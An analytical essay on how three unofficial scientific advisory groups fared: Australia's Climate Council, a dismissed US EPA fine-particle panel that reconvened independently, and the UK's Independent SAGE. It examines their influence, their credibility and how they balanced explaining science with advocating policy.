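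Labor returned to power in 2022. Its climate minister, Chris Bowen, met the former chiefs straight away and held his first news conference with Mullins beside him, as SBS News reported in *Australia's new climate minister pushed on 2030 target by former emergency chiefs*. They were asking for more than they had in 2019, but the new government largely agreed with them. The fires had made their warnings look prescient, which must have helped. Still, the meeting and news conference don't show that Bowen changed a policy because of the chiefs.

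### How much did the campaigning change?

The Council gets wide media coverage. It counted 26,350 media items in 2024–25, which it says was half of all the coverage that Australian climate, energy and environment groups generated. It trained 123 people, among them bushfire survivors and former coal workers, to speak to reporters. Shortly before the Coalition published the costs of its plan for nuclear power stations, the Council sent 180 journalists a note predicting seven flaws in the modelling. It says the modelling contained all seven and that the press widely reported them.

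Labor won the election, and the Council says it helped other groups make nuclear power "politically toxic". An election result has many causes, so nobody can isolate the effect of one charity's briefings and advertisements.

The Council's claims about particular policies are easier to examine. In September 2024 it published a report calling for more rooftop solar power and household batteries. The following April Labor promised A$2.3 billion to cut the price of a typical home battery by about 30 percent. The timing fits the Council's claim to have helped, and the policy matches one of its main recommendations. An internal government document crediting the report would make the case much stronger. The Council also calls the City of Sydney's rule that new homes must be all-electric a "policy win", but the Council made its submission in response to the city's own consultation, so officials were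 already considering the idea.

In 2024–25 the Council made submissions to six government consultations. One went to a parliamentary inquiry into nuclear power, and the Council says the committee used its analysis in a figure. That is good evidence that the committee read the submission and found it useful, but weaker evidence of influence, since the Labor government that had set up the inquiry already opposed nuclear power.

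The Council's boldest claim is that it was "instrumental" in raising the upper end of Australia's 2035 target, a cut in emissions of 62 to 70 percent from 2005 levels, to 70 percent, "a level unlikely to have been achieved without our intervention". But the target came from the Climate Change Authority's advice, as the Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the Authority in 2026 points out. Other groups had also pressed for ambition. *Strengthening the evidence base underpinning Australia’s climate ambition*, from the research group Climateworks Centre, claims that the group informed the target, and says that both the Authority and the Treasury referred to its work. Readers can check those references in the two bodies' advice, but it is much harder to check the Council's claim about what would have happened without its intervention.

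The Council does have a link to the Authority through Hughes, who lost her post as a commissioner in 2013 and helped to found the Council. She joined the Authority in 2022 and is still a director of the Council. She may well have argued for a high target as a member of the Authority, but a minister had appointed her, so the Council's campaigning would not necessarily deserve the credit.

The Council did not get the 2030 target it wanted. It published a plan to cut emissions by 75 percent this decade, but the government's target stayed at 43 percent. Australia is not on course even for that. A government statement in November 2026 projected cuts of 42 percent by 2030 and only 48 percent by 2035, according to Xinhua's *Australia not on track to meet 2030 or 2035 emissions reduction targets* (2026). Emissions had fallen by 6.2 million tonnes in a year, but the Authority said that they needed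 to fall by 25 to 30 million. The shortfall is partly because coal plants are staying open longer (The Queenslander's *Australia set to miss 2030 and 2035 climate targets* (2026)). Vorrath (2026), in *Australia needs to move fast, then "faster again," to hit emissions targets*, describes a push to wind back support for household energy and electric cars just as the Authority was urging the government to speed up. The Authority, as the official adviser, can't make ministers act either, but its advice is at least part of the government's yearly review.

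### A loss of credibility, or a different job?

Critics rightly call the Council an advocacy group, and it no longer disputes the label. The disagreement is about whether advocacy has made its science less reliable. Days before Cyclone Alfred hit the Queensland coast in 2025, the Council put out a statement linking the storm's intensity to "climate pollution", a phrase it chose after audience research. Opinion writers attacked the statement. Amanda McKenzie, the Council's chief executive, replied in a newspaper that the "self-serving coal industry" could tell scientists to pipe down, but people could see the changes for themselves.

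Her reply deals with the critics' motives more than their argument. Warmer oceans do give cyclones more energy and moisture, so the general point was sound. But a statement issued before the storm arrived could not rest on a study of how much climate change had strengthened it. That gives a careful scientist some reason to wait, even though a campaigner has good reason to speak while everyone is watching the weather.

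Despite this, the Council seems to have kept its standing with scientists and sympathetic officials. A researcher from CSIRO, the national science agency, helped review its report on methane. The head of the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, showed the Council's heat map in a speech, and the Authority's chair, Matt Kean, took part in one of the Council's webinars. These favourable examples come from the Council's own annual report, but they would be surprising if experts thought its work was shoddy.

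Wood had predicted that Coalition ministers would discount the Council's work before seeing it, so the Council probably had little credibility with them to lose. It may have made the rift permanent, though, and a future Coalition government would have no obvious reason to consult it. The Council describes itself as a "highly-trusted brand", but public trust has to be measured, as researchers do in experiments on whether advocacy damages trust in scientists.

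On balance, the Council took on a different job and became good at it, but the old one had some value too. A Coalition voter who wants to know whether a heatwave is unusual now has fair reason to be wary of the Council, which has advertised against Coalition policies. The Bureau of Meteorology can still answer the question, and in 2013 Hunt named it as the government's main source of independent scientific advice. But the bureau was not set up to tour the country explaining climate change, as the commissioners did.

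Some people who paid to save the commission evidently don't mind the change. Around the 2025 election, an 85-year-old supporter named Bill told the Council he had donated every month since it began.

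## Can an unofficial panel change a legal air pollution standard?

The scientists whom the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dismissed in October 2018 had a narrower aim than Australia's Climate Council. They mainly wanted to change the federal annual and daily limits on fine particles in outdoor air. These particles, known as PM2.5, are at most 2.5 micrometres across, about a thirtieth the width of a human hair. They come from engines, power stations, factories and wildfires, and can pass through the lungs into the bloodstream. Researchers have linked them to heart disease, lung disease and early death.

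### How the US sets the limit

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set national limits for six common pollutants. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, hears challenges to them, and its ruling in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) describes most of the procedure:

1. EPA staff summarise the latest research in an Integrated Science Assessment.
2. They then write a policy assessment, which sets out the options for keeping or changing the limit.
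3. CASAC, whose seven members the administrator of EPA appoints, reviews this work and recommends any changes.
4. The administrator proposes a limit, takes public comments and makes the final decision.
5. States, companies and campaign groups can ask the court to overturn it.

The administrator has to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the administrator may not consider the cost of meeting a limit when setting it. States with dirty air can consider cost later, when they plan how to clean it up.

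An administrator can reject CASAC's recommendation but must publish reasons for any important difference. If the standard is challenged in court, judges check that the administrator considered the right factors and explained the decision. They otherwise defer to the agency on the science and don't set the standard themselves. An administrator whose committee agrees with the decision is therefore fairly safe in court.

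The Act calls for a thorough review every five years, but EPA has not always met this deadline. *EPA Proposes Tighter Particulate Air Pollution Standards* (Weinhold, 2012) reports that EPA proposed a tighter annual limit in 2012 only after a court ordered it to act on an overdue review. That December, EPA cut the limit from 15 to 12 micrograms per cubic metre.

CASAC's seven members cannot cover all the fields a review involves, such as epidemiology, toxicology, statistics and air chemistry. So for decades, EPA appointed a panel of extra specialists for each pollutant, who discussed the evidence with CASAC in public. The Clean Air Act requires the committee but not the panels, so an administrator could drop a panel without violating the Act's advisory requirements.

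### The dismissed experts reconvene

Andrew Wheeler, then the acting administrator, described closing the particle panel as streamlining. He replaced five members of CASAC at the same time. *Panel touts tougher soot standards, hopes courts will help* (Reilly, 2019) explains that Wheeler's predecessor, Scott Pruitt, had already shortened the review to finish in late 2020 instead of 2022. Pruitt had also barred scientists with EPA research grants from the committee but still allowed members funded by regulated industries.

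The new CASAC had no epidemiologist. It admitted that it lacked expertise and in April 2019 asked for the panel back, but Wheeler refused. Instead, he appointed a pool of consultants who could answer the members' written questions but not join their discussions. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, reported in its *Summary of Draft PA on PM Nov. 2019* (2019) that he also turned down the committee's request to revise the science assessment and review it again.

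By then, the dismissed experts were already working without him. They had organised themselves within days, and in December 2018 they sent CASAC a 34-page letter with 100 pages of attachments. Seventeen of them sent more comments the following March. At least 20 of the 26 original members went on to form the Independent Particulate Matter Review Panel, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Gillings School faculty member joins other experts in independent review* (2019). Its chair was Christopher Frey, an environmental engineer at North Carolina State University who had once chaired CASAC. Most of the other members were academics, but the panel also included a state official and a retired scientist from the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body.

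The panel met in Washington on 10 and 11 October 2019, a year after its dismissal. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a research and advocacy group that had criticised the Trump administration's policies, hosted the meeting, and nobody took a fee. Reed and Goldman (2019), in *The EPA Cut Science Out of Air Pollution Standard-Setting*, promised that the process would follow the official one as closely as possible. The retired EPA official who had cleared the original panel on ethics also carried out the new ethics review. The organisers livestreamed the meeting and set aside time for public comment. The group also published the panel's rules, its list of questions and the members' preliminary comments.

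The panel released its consensus letter on 22 October. It sent the letter to Wheeler and presented it to CASAC, which was to discuss the same EPA policy assessment on 24 October. Legally, the letter had the same status as any other public comment. The panel's meeting was more open than CASAC's in one respect, because EPA had moved CASAC's public comments to a separate teleconference. But the panel couldn't reproduce an ordinary review, in which its members would have questioned EPA's scientists, who would then have revised their assessment.

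The host said it took no position on air quality limits and only wanted the government to follow independent advice. That distinction was hard to maintain once the panel recommended specific limits. Gretchen Goldman, the group's research director, announced that she would urge CASAC to follow the panel. In *The Experts Have Spoken* (Goldman, 2019), she wrote that the panel's advice should "hold the administrator's feet to the fire". The group was clearly campaigning for the panel's limits, though there is no sign that it influenced what they were.

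### From health studies to a number

The panel recommended cutting the annual limit from 12 to between 8 and 10 micrograms per cubic metre, and the daily limit from 35 to between 25 and 30. The annual limit covers long-term exposure, while the daily limit covers short spikes, such as smoke from a wildfire.

Its main argument was that large new studies had found heart attacks, breathing problems and early deaths in places that already met the limits. The government had set the limit of 12 using a review largely completed in 2010. Frey (2019), in *Disbanded EPA clean air science panel found that particle pollution regulations aren't sufficient*, singles out a 2017 study, the largest to date on fine particles in the US. The newer studies covered different populations and used different methods but had similar findings. Laboratory work on animals and controlled experiments on human volunteers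 supported them.

Of the six CASAC members who reviewed the same evidence, two favoured tighter limits and four thought the existing ones were good enough. Those who wanted to keep the annual limit at 12 said there was still substantial uncertainty about the link between fine particles and deaths or serious illness. The committee's chair, Tony Cox, a consultant who had worked for energy and chemical trade groups, had already severely criticised EPA's science assessment, though he said he was committed to an impartial review.

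The doubts had some basis. Nobody can assign people at random to live in dirty air for 20 years, so researchers have to allow for smoking, income and other differences between places. But some studies found an association between pollution and harm even after excluding everyone exposed to more than 12 micrograms. If only exposures above that level were harmful, the association should have disappeared. A hidden difference between cleaner and dirtier places could still explain it, but that becomes less likely when studies with different designs agree.

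Even people who accept the studies have to decide how to derive a limit from them. Each study reports the average concentration its participants were exposed to over the long term, and two administrators used those averages differently. In 2020 Wheeler took the mean across the US studies that relied on air monitors. It was 13.5, so a limit of 12 looked low enough. In 2024 his successor, Michael Regan, used the lowest average from any key US study, 9.3, and set the limit slightly below it.

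Suppose three studies find harm at average concentrations of 9, 13 and 18. A limit of 12 passes Wheeler's test because it is below their mean of 13.3, but it fails Regan's because the first study found harm at 9. Regan's method better fits the legal requirement for a margin of safety, since finding harm in a more polluted city is no reason to discount harm in a cleaner one.

The evidence still didn't require a limit of 9. An area has to meet the limit at its most polluted monitor, and most people there breathe cleaner air. EPA calculated that a limit 15 to 18 percent above the study averages, or about 10.7 to 11, would generally keep exposures below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm. Industry groups argued that this supported a limit of 10. Regan chose 9 to protect people who live where the pollution is worst. The D.C. Circuit accepted his choice without calling it the only reasonable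 one. The panel also went beyond the evidence when it recommended a range of 8 to 10, though it was answering a question about safety that Congress had written into the Act.

### The limit stays at 12, then falls to 9

| Date | Body | Position on the annual limit (micrograms per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Independent panel | 8 to 10 |
| December 2019 | CASAC | No consensus; most members would keep 12 |
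| December 2020 | EPA under Trump | Keep 12 |
| 2022 | CASAC with mostly new members | Majority for 8 to 10, minority for 10 to 11 |
| March 2024 | EPA under Biden | 9 |

When EPA proposed in 2020 to keep the limits unchanged, 19 of the panel's experts replied in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Panel*, they wrote that particles at the permitted levels were probably causing tens of thousands of early deaths in the US each year. Health organisations also cited the panel's letter in *Health Orgs Comment EPA PM NAAQS Proposal*. Wheeler kept the limits anyway. The Act required him to explain a departure from CASAC's advice but not from the panel's, and four official advisers on the split committee agreed with him.

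The panel had half expected this. Frey had told Reilly that its letter would become part of the record in any lawsuit and that "the courts may have the last say". Several groups sued over the 2020 decision, but after Joe Biden became president in January 2021, the court granted EPA's request to pause the case while the agency reconsidered the limit. More than five years later the case was still on hold, so no judge has decided whether Wheeler had good enough reasons to keep the limit at 12.

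The change of president helped the panel's members more directly. Frey joined EPA in 2021 and later ran its research office. In March 2021, Regan dismissed all of CASAC's members and appointed a new committee that included two of the previous members. Elizabeth Sheppard, a biostatistician from the independent panel, became the committee's chair, and Judith Chow, another panellist, joined as a member. EPA also brought back a specialist particle panel, which included several of the experts Wheeler had dismissed.

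The new committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high, and Regan chose the middle of the majority's range. EPA estimated that the new limit would prevent 4,500 early deaths. The panel's much higher figure, "tens of thousands", was for the deaths that pollution at the old limits might cause, not just those that the cut would avoid.

### The attempt to undo it

Industry groups and 25 Republican-led states challenged the new limit in the D.C. Circuit. EPA defended it until Donald Trump returned to office, then told the judges it intended to write a replacement. In November 2025 the agency instead asked the court to strike the limit down, saying that it "confesses error" (Newsday).

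Granting the request would have let EPA skip the usual process for replacing the limit, in which it must publish a proposal, answer comments and justify a weaker limit on health grounds alone. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* describes the request as part of a wider effort by the administration to avoid that process.

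On 26 June 2026 the three judges unanimously rejected the challenge. EPA and the challengers had argued that any revision needed the kind of "thorough review" that the Act requires every five years, which EPA admitted it had not done. The court held that the agency may revise a standard sooner, and on a narrower set of new studies, when the science changes. It also rejected the complaint that Regan had ignored costs, which the Supreme Court had long ago barred EPA from considering.

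On 28 August the industry groups and the states asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling (Lotshaw, 2026, *Industries, States Take Soot Rule Fight To Supreme Court*). In a supporting brief, Shapiro and Burrus (*Amicus Brief*) argue that EPA assessed the new research selectively and that many places cannot meet the limit because of wildfire smoke and dust. The D.C. Circuit answered objections like the second by saying that Congress allowed for such places through the way EPA enforces a limit. Both petitions were apparently still pending on 17 November 2026 (Jones, 2026, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*).

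The limit is 9 for now, but it has had little effect so far. EPA must decide which areas exceed it before those areas have to draw up plans. A federal judge in California has ordered the agency to finish that list by 6 February 2027. EPA has appealed, but in October it started consulting the states, while telling them that it did not think the limit should take effect. Some counties close to the limit may also avoid being listed because a widely used type of monitor seems to read too high.

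The June ruling could even help the current EPA. The law firm Bracewell (2026) pointed out that if one administrator can tighten a limit without a full review, another can presumably try to loosen one the same way. That second administrator would still have to show that the weaker limit protects health.

### The panel or the election?

The new standard probably required a change of administration, although the dates make the panel look influential. The panel recommended 8 to 10 in 2019, and the government chose 9 five years later. The same scientists gave nearly the same advice to two administrations, and only the second acted on it. Wheeler had looked at the evidence and rejected it, and nothing suggests that he would have changed his mind in a second term.

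The agency also had to give the court reasons for reversing itself, and it relied partly on studies published after the earlier review, including the one with the average of 9.3. Replacing the committee's members does not fully explain its unanimity, because one of the two who stayed had supported 12 in 2019 and changed his mind after seeing the newer evidence.

The panel was one of several sources of pressure. In September 2019, a month before the panel met, EPA staff had suggested that the existing limits might be too weak. Soon after Biden took office, he ordered a review of the 2020 decision, and a group of states then filed a *States Petition to EPA for Administrative Reconsideration of Final PM NAAQS* (2021). The D.C. Circuit's 37-page ruling on the new limit repeatedly discusses CASAC's advice but never mentions the independent panel.

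The panel also wanted to cut the daily limit, but EPA's staff concluded in 2020 that the evidence supported lowering only the annual one. Regan lowered the annual limit and left the daily one at 35, even though most members of his own CASAC wanted to reduce it. So the panel didn't win the cut that the staff hadn't supported, even under a sympathetic administration in which the panel's former chair held a senior post.

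The best argument for the panel's influence is that several members later returned to official work, having already spent a year on the evidence and agreed on a range. That may well have saved time and made the new CASAC more confident. But the match between the panel's range and CASAC's is weaker evidence because some of the same people helped write both. Frey and Sheppard were prominent in their field before the panel existed, and a Biden administration might have appointed them anyway. No known internal EPA document traces the choice of 9 to the 2019 letter.

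The panel probably made the change a little easier but did not cause it. Its letter might have mattered more if Trump had won in 2020. The lawsuit over Wheeler's decision would have gone ahead, and the judges would have had to decide how much weight to give 20 experts he had dismissed.

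## What happened when Independent SAGE both explained the science and argued for policies?

While the American particle panel wanted to change two numbers in one regulation, Independent SAGE advised on nearly everything the British government did about Covid-19, from reopening schools to vaccine patents. It spoke to the public at least as much as to officials.

In spring 2020 ministers repeatedly said they were "following the science", but refused to publish SAGE's minutes or say who sat on it. On 24 April the Guardian revealed that two political advisers from Downing Street, Dominic Cummings and Ben Warner, had attended meetings. Downing Street replied that the two men had not taken part in the discussions. According to *Bespoke science*, a paper on ad hoc advisory committees, Downing Street staff had attended meetings regularly since 20 February.

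David King complained that without transparency nobody could tell whether ministers were really following scientific advice (Research Professional News' *‘Independent Sage’ aims to show scientists can provide advice*). He held his group's first meeting in public on 4 May, with a dozen researchers on Zoom. He also disagreed with the government's policy from the start. According to a July 2020 blog post from CRASSH, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, he traced the idea for the group back to February, when he noticed Britain departing from the World Health Organization's advice to test widely.

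### Did it force SAGE to open up?

The government published the names of most SAGE participants on the day of Independent SAGE's first meeting. King said he didn't think this was a coincidence. Deenan Pillay, a virologist who later chaired the group, told the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic that the names came out during the first briefing, and added an exclamation mark (Pillay (2023), in *Module 2*). But he had been more cautious in 2021, when the journalist Laurie Clarke investigated the group for the BMJ, a medical journal, and would not claim that the group had influenced the date (Clarke, *Covid-19’s rebel scientists*).

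His caution seems right. Officials asked every participant for permission and left out those who refused, according to the government's list, *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE)* (2020). Asking everyone takes time, so they had probably already decided to publish when the group met. They had been under pressure since the Cummings story ten days earlier, and had released a first batch of SAGE's papers in March, before the group existed. King's plans were in the newspapers by 3 May, so he may have sped up publication by a few days at most.

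The group can more plausibly claim to have kept up the pressure afterwards. SAGE later published its past minutes and promised to publish later ones within a month. *COVID-19 and science advice on the 'Grand Stage'* notes that the government had never before released them during an emergency. Allyson Pollock, a public health professor who left the group and became one of its sharpest critics, still credits it with achieving a lot on SAGE's membership and minutes. But reporters and other academics were demanding the same things, so the group's share of the influence can't be isolated.

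Holly Jarman of the University of Michigan and her colleagues concluded that SAGE had become more transparent during the pandemic but no more autonomous (Research Professional News). The government still controlled its membership, set its questions and supplied its secretariat, whereas Independent SAGE chose its own members and questions.

### A rival that mostly agreed with SAGE

The government ended its daily televised briefings in late June 2020, and Independent SAGE began weekly ones that Friday. One of its two mathematicians, Christina Pagel or Kit Yates, usually presented the latest figures. The scientists sometimes then launched a report or introduced a guest, and they finished by taking questions from reporters and the public. By December 2023 they had held 139 briefings and published 62 reports and 50 short statements, all without pay, according to Independent SAGE's *About*.

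Their reports often dealt with how to carry out a policy. In May 2020 they said that delaying reopening schools by two weeks might halve children's risk of infection. They objected when the government hired private companies to trace the contacts of infected people, and proposed using local public health teams instead, with money and food for anyone who had to isolate. They sometimes backed the government, for example when it lengthened the gap between vaccine doses in early 2021.

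Several members also advised the government. Susan Michie, a health psychologist at University College London, belonged to both Independent SAGE and SPI-B, SAGE's subgroup on behaviour. Clarke counted six SPI-B members among the seven people on Independent SAGE's behavioural panel. Kamlesh Khunti, a diabetes specialist, began attending SAGE in September 2020, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 11 October 2023* (2023), and stayed in Independent SAGE until May 2021.

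People on both sides told Clarke that the two groups had never had a working relationship, even though they shared members. The groups rarely disagreed, however. In October 2020 Independent SAGE called for new restrictions, but it did not ask for a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to slow the spread, until SAGE had done so. In a 2022 journal article about their first year, Independent SAGE's members wrote that they knew of no occasion when they had fundamentally disagreed with SAGE's advice.

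Independent SAGE's members disagreed mainly with ministers. SAGE's scientists had instructions not to recommend policies, while Independent SAGE could say publicly what it thought the government should do. Much of what it added was therefore publicity and advocacy, along with the public health expertise that Pillay thought SAGE lacked.

### How many people heard it?

Clarke reported more than 85,000 media citations between May 2020 and October 2021, or about 160 a day, though the count probably includes the same story in many outlets. The briefings drew a small live audience. By the group's own figures, an average of 1,200 to 1,500 people watched live on YouTube and another 300 on Twitter, while 10,000 to 20,000 watched later.

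Most people who came across the group did so through the news. Pollock attributed this to a slick media operation run by King's son Zack, a public relations executive. Pagel thought it was partly because scientists who advised the government were reluctant to speak to the press. If she was right, the group's citations are a poor measure of how much people trusted it, because they partly reflect that reluctance.

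Scientists disagreed about Independent SAGE. Richard Horton, the editor of the Lancet, wrote that the group had "set a new standard for science policy making". Francois Balloux, who directs a genetics institute at University College London, told Clarke that its members "started convincing themselves of increasingly implausible things".

### Arguing for elimination

In June 2020 Independent SAGE backed "zero covid", which meant suppressing the virus and eventually eliminating it, as China and New Zealand were trying to do. The members argued that countries that suppressed the virus did better on both health and the economy, so there was no need to choose between them. They also said they wanted as few restrictions as possible, and would rather ventilate public buildings than close them.

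David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, objected to scientists taking such positions at all. He told Clarke that experts can assess some of the harms and benefits of each option, but cannot conclude what people should do unless the answer is "barn-door obvious". Pillay held a similar view before the pandemic. He changed his mind because the response was already political, and came to believe that scientists who could speak to the public should not be shy about doing so. Michie, drawing on her time as an official adviser, has since asked whether scientists have a social responsibility to challenge politicians who go against the evidence (Michie (2024), in *Reflections on UK science–policy relationships in the light of Covid-19*).

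In their 2022 article, the members accepted that they had been what Pielke calls issue advocates. They had been less clear about this in 2020, when King insisted that the group gave scientific advice, not political advice. Its website carried the slogan "Following the Science" as a dig at ministers, but both the slogan and the ministers' version misleadingly implied that the science settled the policy.

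The case for elimination also had a practical weakness, because New Zealand's success did not show that Britain could do the same after a large first wave. The members accepted that a policy that works in a high-trust country may fail in a low-trust one. There was better evidence for their call to act early, which SAGE had also advised. Heather Hallett, who chairs the Covid inquiry, concluded that a circuit breaker in September 2020 could have shortened the November lockdown and might have avoided it altogether (Hallett, in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*). Her conclusion does not show that Britain could have eliminated the virus, though.

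The UK government never publicly considered elimination. The idea got further in Scotland, and some left-wing politicians in Westminster endorsed it. Pagel told Clarke that the people who took up the group's recommendations were "the ones without that much power". James Wilsdon, a professor of research policy who had studied the group, suggested that by making an even stronger case for lockdown, it might have moved the whole debate in that direction. That is possible, but ministers also had SAGE's own warnings and data on rising hospital admissions. The members were more modest, writing that their effect on Westminster was "at best indirect" and that they did better with the devolved and local governments.

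### Should advisers speak with one voice?

When Independent SAGE launched, its member Anthony Costello promised that it would bring together different viewpoints because scientific advice depends on debate. But within five months, the group had refused to publish a colleague's disagreement.

In July 2020 Pollock opposed the group's support for compulsory face coverings, because she thought the evidence on benefits and harms was too weak to justify a new law. She also had doubts about mass testing, so she declined to endorse the reports on either subject and asked to add a note giving her reasons. Other members objected. Pillay wrote in an email that publishing minority reports or highlighting major differences "will significantly reduce our impact". Gabriel Scally, a public health doctor, agreed that the group's influence depended on a unified voice. That September the group renewed its membership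 and left Pollock out. It would not discuss her departure with Clarke, but said that all members had to follow a code of conduct.

The members had a serious argument for unity. A body with no statutory role can't make a minister respond, so it has to persuade, and a divided report is less persuasive. They also pointed to research on how the food, alcohol and gambling industries stress the complexity of a problem to delay regulation. On masks, they argued that a trial measuring how well masks protect other people would be too hard to run in time, so they should act on evidence that was sufficient even if not conclusive.

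The American air pollution case partly supports Pillay's fear, since CASAC's split in 2019 made it easier for Andrew Wheeler to keep the old limit. But publishing a minority view doesn't always weaken a recommendation. The new CASAC was divided too, over how far to tighten the limit, and the government still tightened it.

Pollock had the better case. In his email, Pillay justified leaving out her objections by citing their effect on the group's influence, but did not say that she was wrong. Readers of the mask report could not tell that a professor of public health on the panel had refused to endorse it. They would probably have taken the panel's apparent agreement as evidence, which was reasonable only if the group had been willing to show disagreement. An official committee could also make this mistake, but Independent SAGE had told the public that it existed to open up scientific debate.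 It could have kept a clear recommendation at the top of each report and printed Pollock's reasons at the end.

### The Citizens and the borrowed name

Independent SAGE, which presented itself as a group of academics, had professional help from the start. The Citizens, a campaigning journalism organisation founded by Carole Cadwalladr, streamed its briefings, ran its website and social media, and dealt with reporters. Cadwalladr is best known for exposing how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data. The Citizens also held a fundraiser for the group, which raised about £40,000 from 1,600 donors. The Citizens had its own grants, including $450,000 from Luminate, the investment company of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar.

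Independent SAGE's website disclosed that The Citizens and Zack King gave it media support. That made the group sound like a client, but Cadwalladr called herself its "parent" on Twitter and listed it in a 2021 blog post among projects The Citizens had been running "in stealth mode". Balloux told Clarke that the connection itself was less of a problem than the group's image as a spontaneous movement of concerned academics.

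Both organisations say that The Citizens had no say in the scientists' advice, and Clarke reports nothing to contradict them. But the promotion did cause harm. In 2021 The Citizens made a video for the group with footage doctored so that Boris Johnson and his two chief advisers, Chris Whitty and Patrick Vallance, appeared to have nothing to say about the pandemic. It took the video down after a backlash. That July it tweeted a list of the government's vaccine advisers and encouraged followers to ask them whether they believed long covid was "in the mind". A senior scientist called this an invitation to harassment, while The Citizens said critics had deliberately misinterpreted it. Such material could hurt the group's members even if they hadn't written it, because the campaign relied partly on their reputations.

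The group's name caused trouble sooner. On 22 May 2020 Angela Rayner, Labour's deputy leader, tweeted that SAGE had concluded that 1 June was too soon to reopen schools, when the advice had come from Independent SAGE. She tried to clarify, then deleted the tweets after critics accused her of spreading misinformation. Broadcasters made the same mistake with some of the group's members, who had to correct them on air.

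King said he did not see his group as a rival and only wanted to supplement the official advice. But some official advisers took the word "independent" as a slight. Gavin Morgan, a psychologist on SPI-B, felt that the group was almost challenging his colleagues' professionalism. Ian Boyd, a member of SAGE, called the name a device to create friction. The name also gave the group some of SAGE's authority before it had earned any itself. Members of the group later acknowledged that the name could confuse people.

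### The warning about 100,000 cases a day

In July 2021, shortly before England lifted its last restrictions, members of the group signed a letter to the Lancet that called the plan "a dangerous and unethical experiment". They highlighted a warning that cases could reach 100,000 a day. According to Clarke, cases peaked at about 45,000 a day. She cited the letter as an example of why the group had become synonymous with alarmism in some circles.

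The figure came from the health secretary, who was lifting the restrictions anyway, so he and the signatories made the same mistake about the numbers. In its defence, the group said that people had been more careful than the new rules required, and that Britain still had much higher infection and death rates than most of its European neighbours. Both points may be true, but a forecast of what happens when a government lifts restrictions has to account for how people will behave. Infections rose again that winter, when the more transmissible Omicron variant arrived, but that rise doesn't show whether the July warning was right.

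### Who has evaluated the group, and how?

The group's members have published two journal articles about its work. For the 2022 article, they reviewed the literature on science advice and their own minutes and recordings, and agreed on the main lessons. Every author had belonged to the group. This method is good for learning what the members intended, but it can't establish whether they succeeded. The article is most useful where it goes against the authors' interests, such as when they admit their limited influence or warn that like-minded scientists are prone to groupthink.

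The later article, *Independent SAGE as an example of effective public dialogue on scientific research* (Greenhalgh, Costello, Cruickshank et al., 2025), has fifteen authors. It looks back on four years of broadcasting and draws out principles for other groups to follow. Although its title calls the dialogue effective, the article also proposes research into what makes informal advisory groups work. Showing that the dialogue was effective would take something like a comparison of what viewers and similar non-viewers understood or did.

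Outside assessments of Independent SAGE have different weaknesses. The CRASSH post relied mainly on press coverage from the group's first ten weeks. Clarke's article is the best source on the disputes because she interviewed supporters and opponents and obtained internal emails, but she did not try to measure how common each view was among scientists.

*COVID-19 advocacy bias in the BMJ*, a statistical study, is the most hostile assessment. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher known for his work on bias in science, posted it as a preprint in June 2024 with three colleagues, including Kepp and Cristea. They picked 16 people who had been members or key advisers of Independent SAGE and had also signed a letter calling for continued measures alongside vaccines. They then counted how often these people's names appeared on items in the BMJ, and did the same for four other groups of 16. One group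 consisted of British signatories of the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed protecting the vulnerable and lifting restrictions for everyone else.

| Group of 16 | BMJ authorships, 2016–19 | BMJ authorships, 2020–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent SAGE advocates | 88 | 385 |
| Leading SAGE members | 4 | 24 |
| Great Barrington signatories | 0 | 6 |
| Most-cited UK scientists | 32 | 24 |
| UK scientists with most Covid-19 papers | 9 | 36 |

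The preprint's main finding is that the advocates appeared 16 times as often as SAGE's leading members during the pandemic. But they had appeared 22 times as often before it, when Independent SAGE didn't exist. That earlier ratio is unreliable because SAGE's members had appeared only four times. The advocates' lead over the scientists who published most on Covid-19 rose only slightly, from about 10 times to 11. Their lead grew sharply only over the most-cited scientists. Much of the gap therefore reflects who the advocates were. One wrote for the BMJ as a freelance journalist and produced 180 opinion pieces in those four years, nearly half of the advocates' total. The other 15 still appeared more than eight times as often as SAGE's 16.

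Kepp and colleagues chose to study the group more closely after noticing how often its members appeared, which made them more likely to find a large difference. They had no figures on how many articles each group submitted, so they can't tell whether editors favoured the advocates or the advocates wrote more. They also suspected collusion in peer review, but found advocates among the reviewers of only nine of the 64 papers they checked. All four authors disclosed that the BMJ had rejected Covid-19 papers of theirs in ways they considered unethical.

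Still, the study shows that one side of a policy dispute had far more space than the other in the BMJ, a leading medical journal. The journal had other ties to the group. Its editor had chaired one of the group's sessions, and the journal had worked with the group on two events. But it also published Clarke's investigation, so it did not shield the group from criticism. The researchers did not set out to judge whether the group's advice was right, so their count is better evidence about the journal than about Independent SAGE.

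### The inquiry's silence, and the group's

The Covid inquiry asked members of Independent SAGE, including Pillay and Costello, for written evidence (Costello, 2023, in *Response to UK COVID-19 Inquiry*). But when Hallett published her report on political decision-making in November 2025, her statement did not mention the group. She said that SAGE had given high-quality advice at extreme pace, and that the repeated claim to be "following the science" had given the false impression that ministers acted on its advice alone.

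Some of the inquiry's other findings match the group's complaints. According to the summary reposted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), SAGE had found its experts through existing networks and had no system for making sure they covered enough fields. The inquiry recommended recruiting them openly (East Devon Watch). Many other people had made similar criticisms, so the agreement doesn't show that Independent SAGE persuaded anyone. In a submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), one participant argued that nobody had presented a convincing alternative to SAGE.

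The government stood SAGE down in February 2022, but Independent SAGE was still meeting that September, Research Professional News reported in *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies has not been activated since Covid*. King had left in 2021, having started a similar group on climate change. The remaining members ended their regular briefings and reports in December 2023 but have not formally disbanded. They still post on Substack and say they could start again if circumstances change.

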